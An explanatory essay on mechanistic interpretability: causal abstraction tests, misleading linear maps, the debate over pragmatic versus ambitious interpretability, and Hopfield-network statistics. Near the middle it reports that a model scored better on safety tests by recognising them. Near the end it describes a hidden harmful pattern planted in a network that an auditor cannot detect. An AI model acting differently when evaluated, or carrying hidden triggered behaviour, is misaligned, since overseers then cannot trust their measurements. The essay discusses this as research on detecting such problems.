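A common example is a task with four inputs. The answer is "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. One algorithm works out $L$, whether the first pair matches, and $R$, whether the second does, and then checks whether $L$ equals $R$. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, points out that looking at a trained network's weights does not reveal whether it works this way. Researchers can test it with an interchange intervention:

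1. They run the network on a base input, such as A, A, B, C. Here $L$ is true and $R$ is false, so the answer is "no".
2. They run it on a source input, such as D, E, F, F. Here $L$ is false and $R$ is true, so the answer is again "no".
3. They repeat the base run, but replace the activations that they believe store $L$ with those from the source run.
4. They check the answer. $L$ and $R$ should now both be false, so the algorithm predicts "yes".

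Since both inputs give "no" on their own, a "yes" is good evidence that the network stores $L$ separately. Researchers score an algorithm by the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers train a reversible map from the activations to new variables, one of which should be $L$. The result depends heavily on which maps they allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without any restriction on the map, almost any algorithm for a task counts as a summary of any network that solves it. Their main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then still contain all the information in the input, so a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself.

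They also tried this on language models with random weights. In a typical test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". An algorithm for this task scored 100%, although the models had learned nothing. These models serve as a control, like the shuffled brains in fly research, because a method that finds the algorithm in them cannot show that a trained model uses it. Simple maps were more informative, since rotations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

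### Features that only the map connects

Simple maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a variable representing the carry in Llama 3.1 8B as the language model added two-digit numbers. Adding 27 and 64 produces a carry and gives 91, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If researchers copy the absence of a carry from the second sum into the first, the answer should be 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found one that passed this swap test well. When the team deleted the two directions the map used, the model's addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely relied on them.

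A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a number $d$ in the activations is 1 when there is a carry and −1 when there is not, but the model never uses it. Another number, $s$, raises or lowers the answer. A linear map can describe the pair by two new variables:

$$u = d, \qquad v = s - kd$$

If an experimenter replaces $u$ with its value $d'$ from another run, keeps $v$ and converts back, the second number becomes

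$$s' = s + k(d' - d)$$

The swap changes $s$, although $d$ has no effect on $s$ in the model. With a suitable $k$, the answer moves by ten in the direction the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues could also make the carry signal shift the answer by amounts other than ten. In another model, they used the gender of a sentence's subject to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although no rule of English links the two.

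One weakness of the deletion test, also seen with the microprocessor, is that other parts may make up for the deleted ones. The test is still useful because a swap shows only that researchers can control the output through a variable, not that the model normally uses that variable to produce it.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 30 ways of scoring explanations on ten systems with known explanations, including a gas, the Ising model and the 6502 microprocessor. Only scores based on interventions reliably separated right explanations from wrong ones, and only if the test also disturbed the parts the explanation left out. About 30 interventions were usually enough. But if an explanation fails on a share $p$ of inputs, a researcher who picks inputs at random needs about $3/p$ tests for a 95% chance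 of seeing it fail, or about three million tests if it fails on one input in a million.

Even a perfect score does not guarantee understanding. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) says that exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is located.

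Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), ask for more. They require an explanation to be:

- Model-level: it concerns the network itself.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- Causal-mechanistic: it traces how causes lead to the output.
- Falsifiable: a test could prove it wrong.

The carry variable in Llama passes a falsifiable test but arguably fails the ontic requirement, because only the map joins its two halves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view depends on the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that many networks have no compact description, those explanations may exist but be too long to use.

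### Doing without a full explanation

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should stop trying to explain networks from the bottom up. They compare networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, which scientists study through large-scale patterns. They doubt anyone can compress a terabyte of weights into an explanation a person could grasp. They prefer to start with a concept such as honesty, find the pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with it, and adjust that pattern.

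Meteorology only partly supports these proposals. Forecasters ignore molecules, but Charney decided what else to leave out by estimating the size of each term in equations he already trusted. Researchers can also misread large-scale patterns when nobody knows how they arise, as with the rhythms in the 6502 microprocessor or Hewitt's steering direction, which had four different effects.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also gave up on near-complete reverse engineering, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in late 2025. It argued that more researchers who share its goals should take a pragmatic approach. The team had spent much of 2024 on feature dictionaries, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. The scores improved, but the team could not tell how much the improvement mattered. It learned more from practical tests.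 For example, it had expected classifiers built on dictionary features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a real safety goal. It tries simple methods such as prompting first, and develops new ones only if those fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example to follow. The rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's safety tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with test recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of the model to correct the misleading measurement, but the correction was only partial, so the true rate remains uncertain.

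Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find what is going wrong. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability methods take extra resources and have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so researchers will keep whatever scores best, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from modest steps.

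*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives examples of understanding that proved useful. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method for examining an image network to find a more accurate one. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue repeated sequences, later led to better designs for other kinds of model.

The pragmatists are right that a measure of progress should be tied to something people care about. But proxy tasks can still hide failures, just as average scores hid the weather networks' inability to forecast the strongest storms. If methods that did well on proxy tasks repeatedly failed on new models or in rare, dangerous situations, that would be strong evidence against the programme.

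### Interchangeable parts and rare behaviour

Lillicrap and Kording's point that gas atoms are interchangeable also counts against the proposals from physics, since each weight in a network may do a different job. Physicists have a good reply, because they have long studied systems whose parts all differ. In a spin glass, for example, magnetic atoms sit at random places in a metal, so the coupling varies from pair to pair, and some pairs favour pointing the same way while others favour opposite ways. Physicists can still calculate the average energy per atom from the statistics of the couplings, without knowing each one, because that average is nearly the same for almost every large sample.

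Simon and colleagues trace the physics of deep learning back to work that applied this idea to memory. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network of $N$ neurons, each either $+1$ or $-1$, that stores $P$ random patterns in its weights:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu}$$

Here $\xi_i^{\mu}$ is the value of neuron $i$ in pattern $\mu$. When the network is in one of its stored patterns, each neuron receives a signal of size 1 towards its correct value, plus interference from the other patterns of typical size $\sqrt{P/N}$. A neuron flips if the interference outweighs the signal. For 1,000 neurons this gives:

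| Patterns stored | Typical interference | Neurons that flip at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 138 | 0.37 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 13 |

Flipped neurons disturb other neurons. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated that when the network stores more than about 0.138 patterns per neuron, these errors multiply and it loses nearly all its memories. Anyone can use this result without reading the weights, so a theory can be useful even when the parts are not interchangeable.

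The same network shows why rare behaviour is a harder problem. Suppose someone secretly adds a harmful pattern to the 50 already stored. The typical size of a weight rises by only 1%, and the theory still correctly predicts that the network will recall its patterns reliably. The network will now also recall the harmful pattern whenever an input resembles it closely enough. An auditor who knew only the statistics could estimate how many patterns the network holds but could not identify any of them.

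Trained networks are also hard to analyse because their weights reflect the structure of real data rather than random patterns. Méloux and colleagues cite Warren Weaver's term "organized complexity" for such systems, which are too orderly for simple averaging and too complicated to solve directly. Simon and colleagues accept that they need a theory of data as well as a theory of learning, and they aim more for accurate predictions of average behaviour than for worst-case guarantees.

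Statistical methods can still help with rare events if researchers specify which event to look for. Greenspan and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who tested ways to estimate how often small language models produce outputs too rare to appear in random sampling. Their methods, which require a researcher to specify the output first, did better than simply counting.
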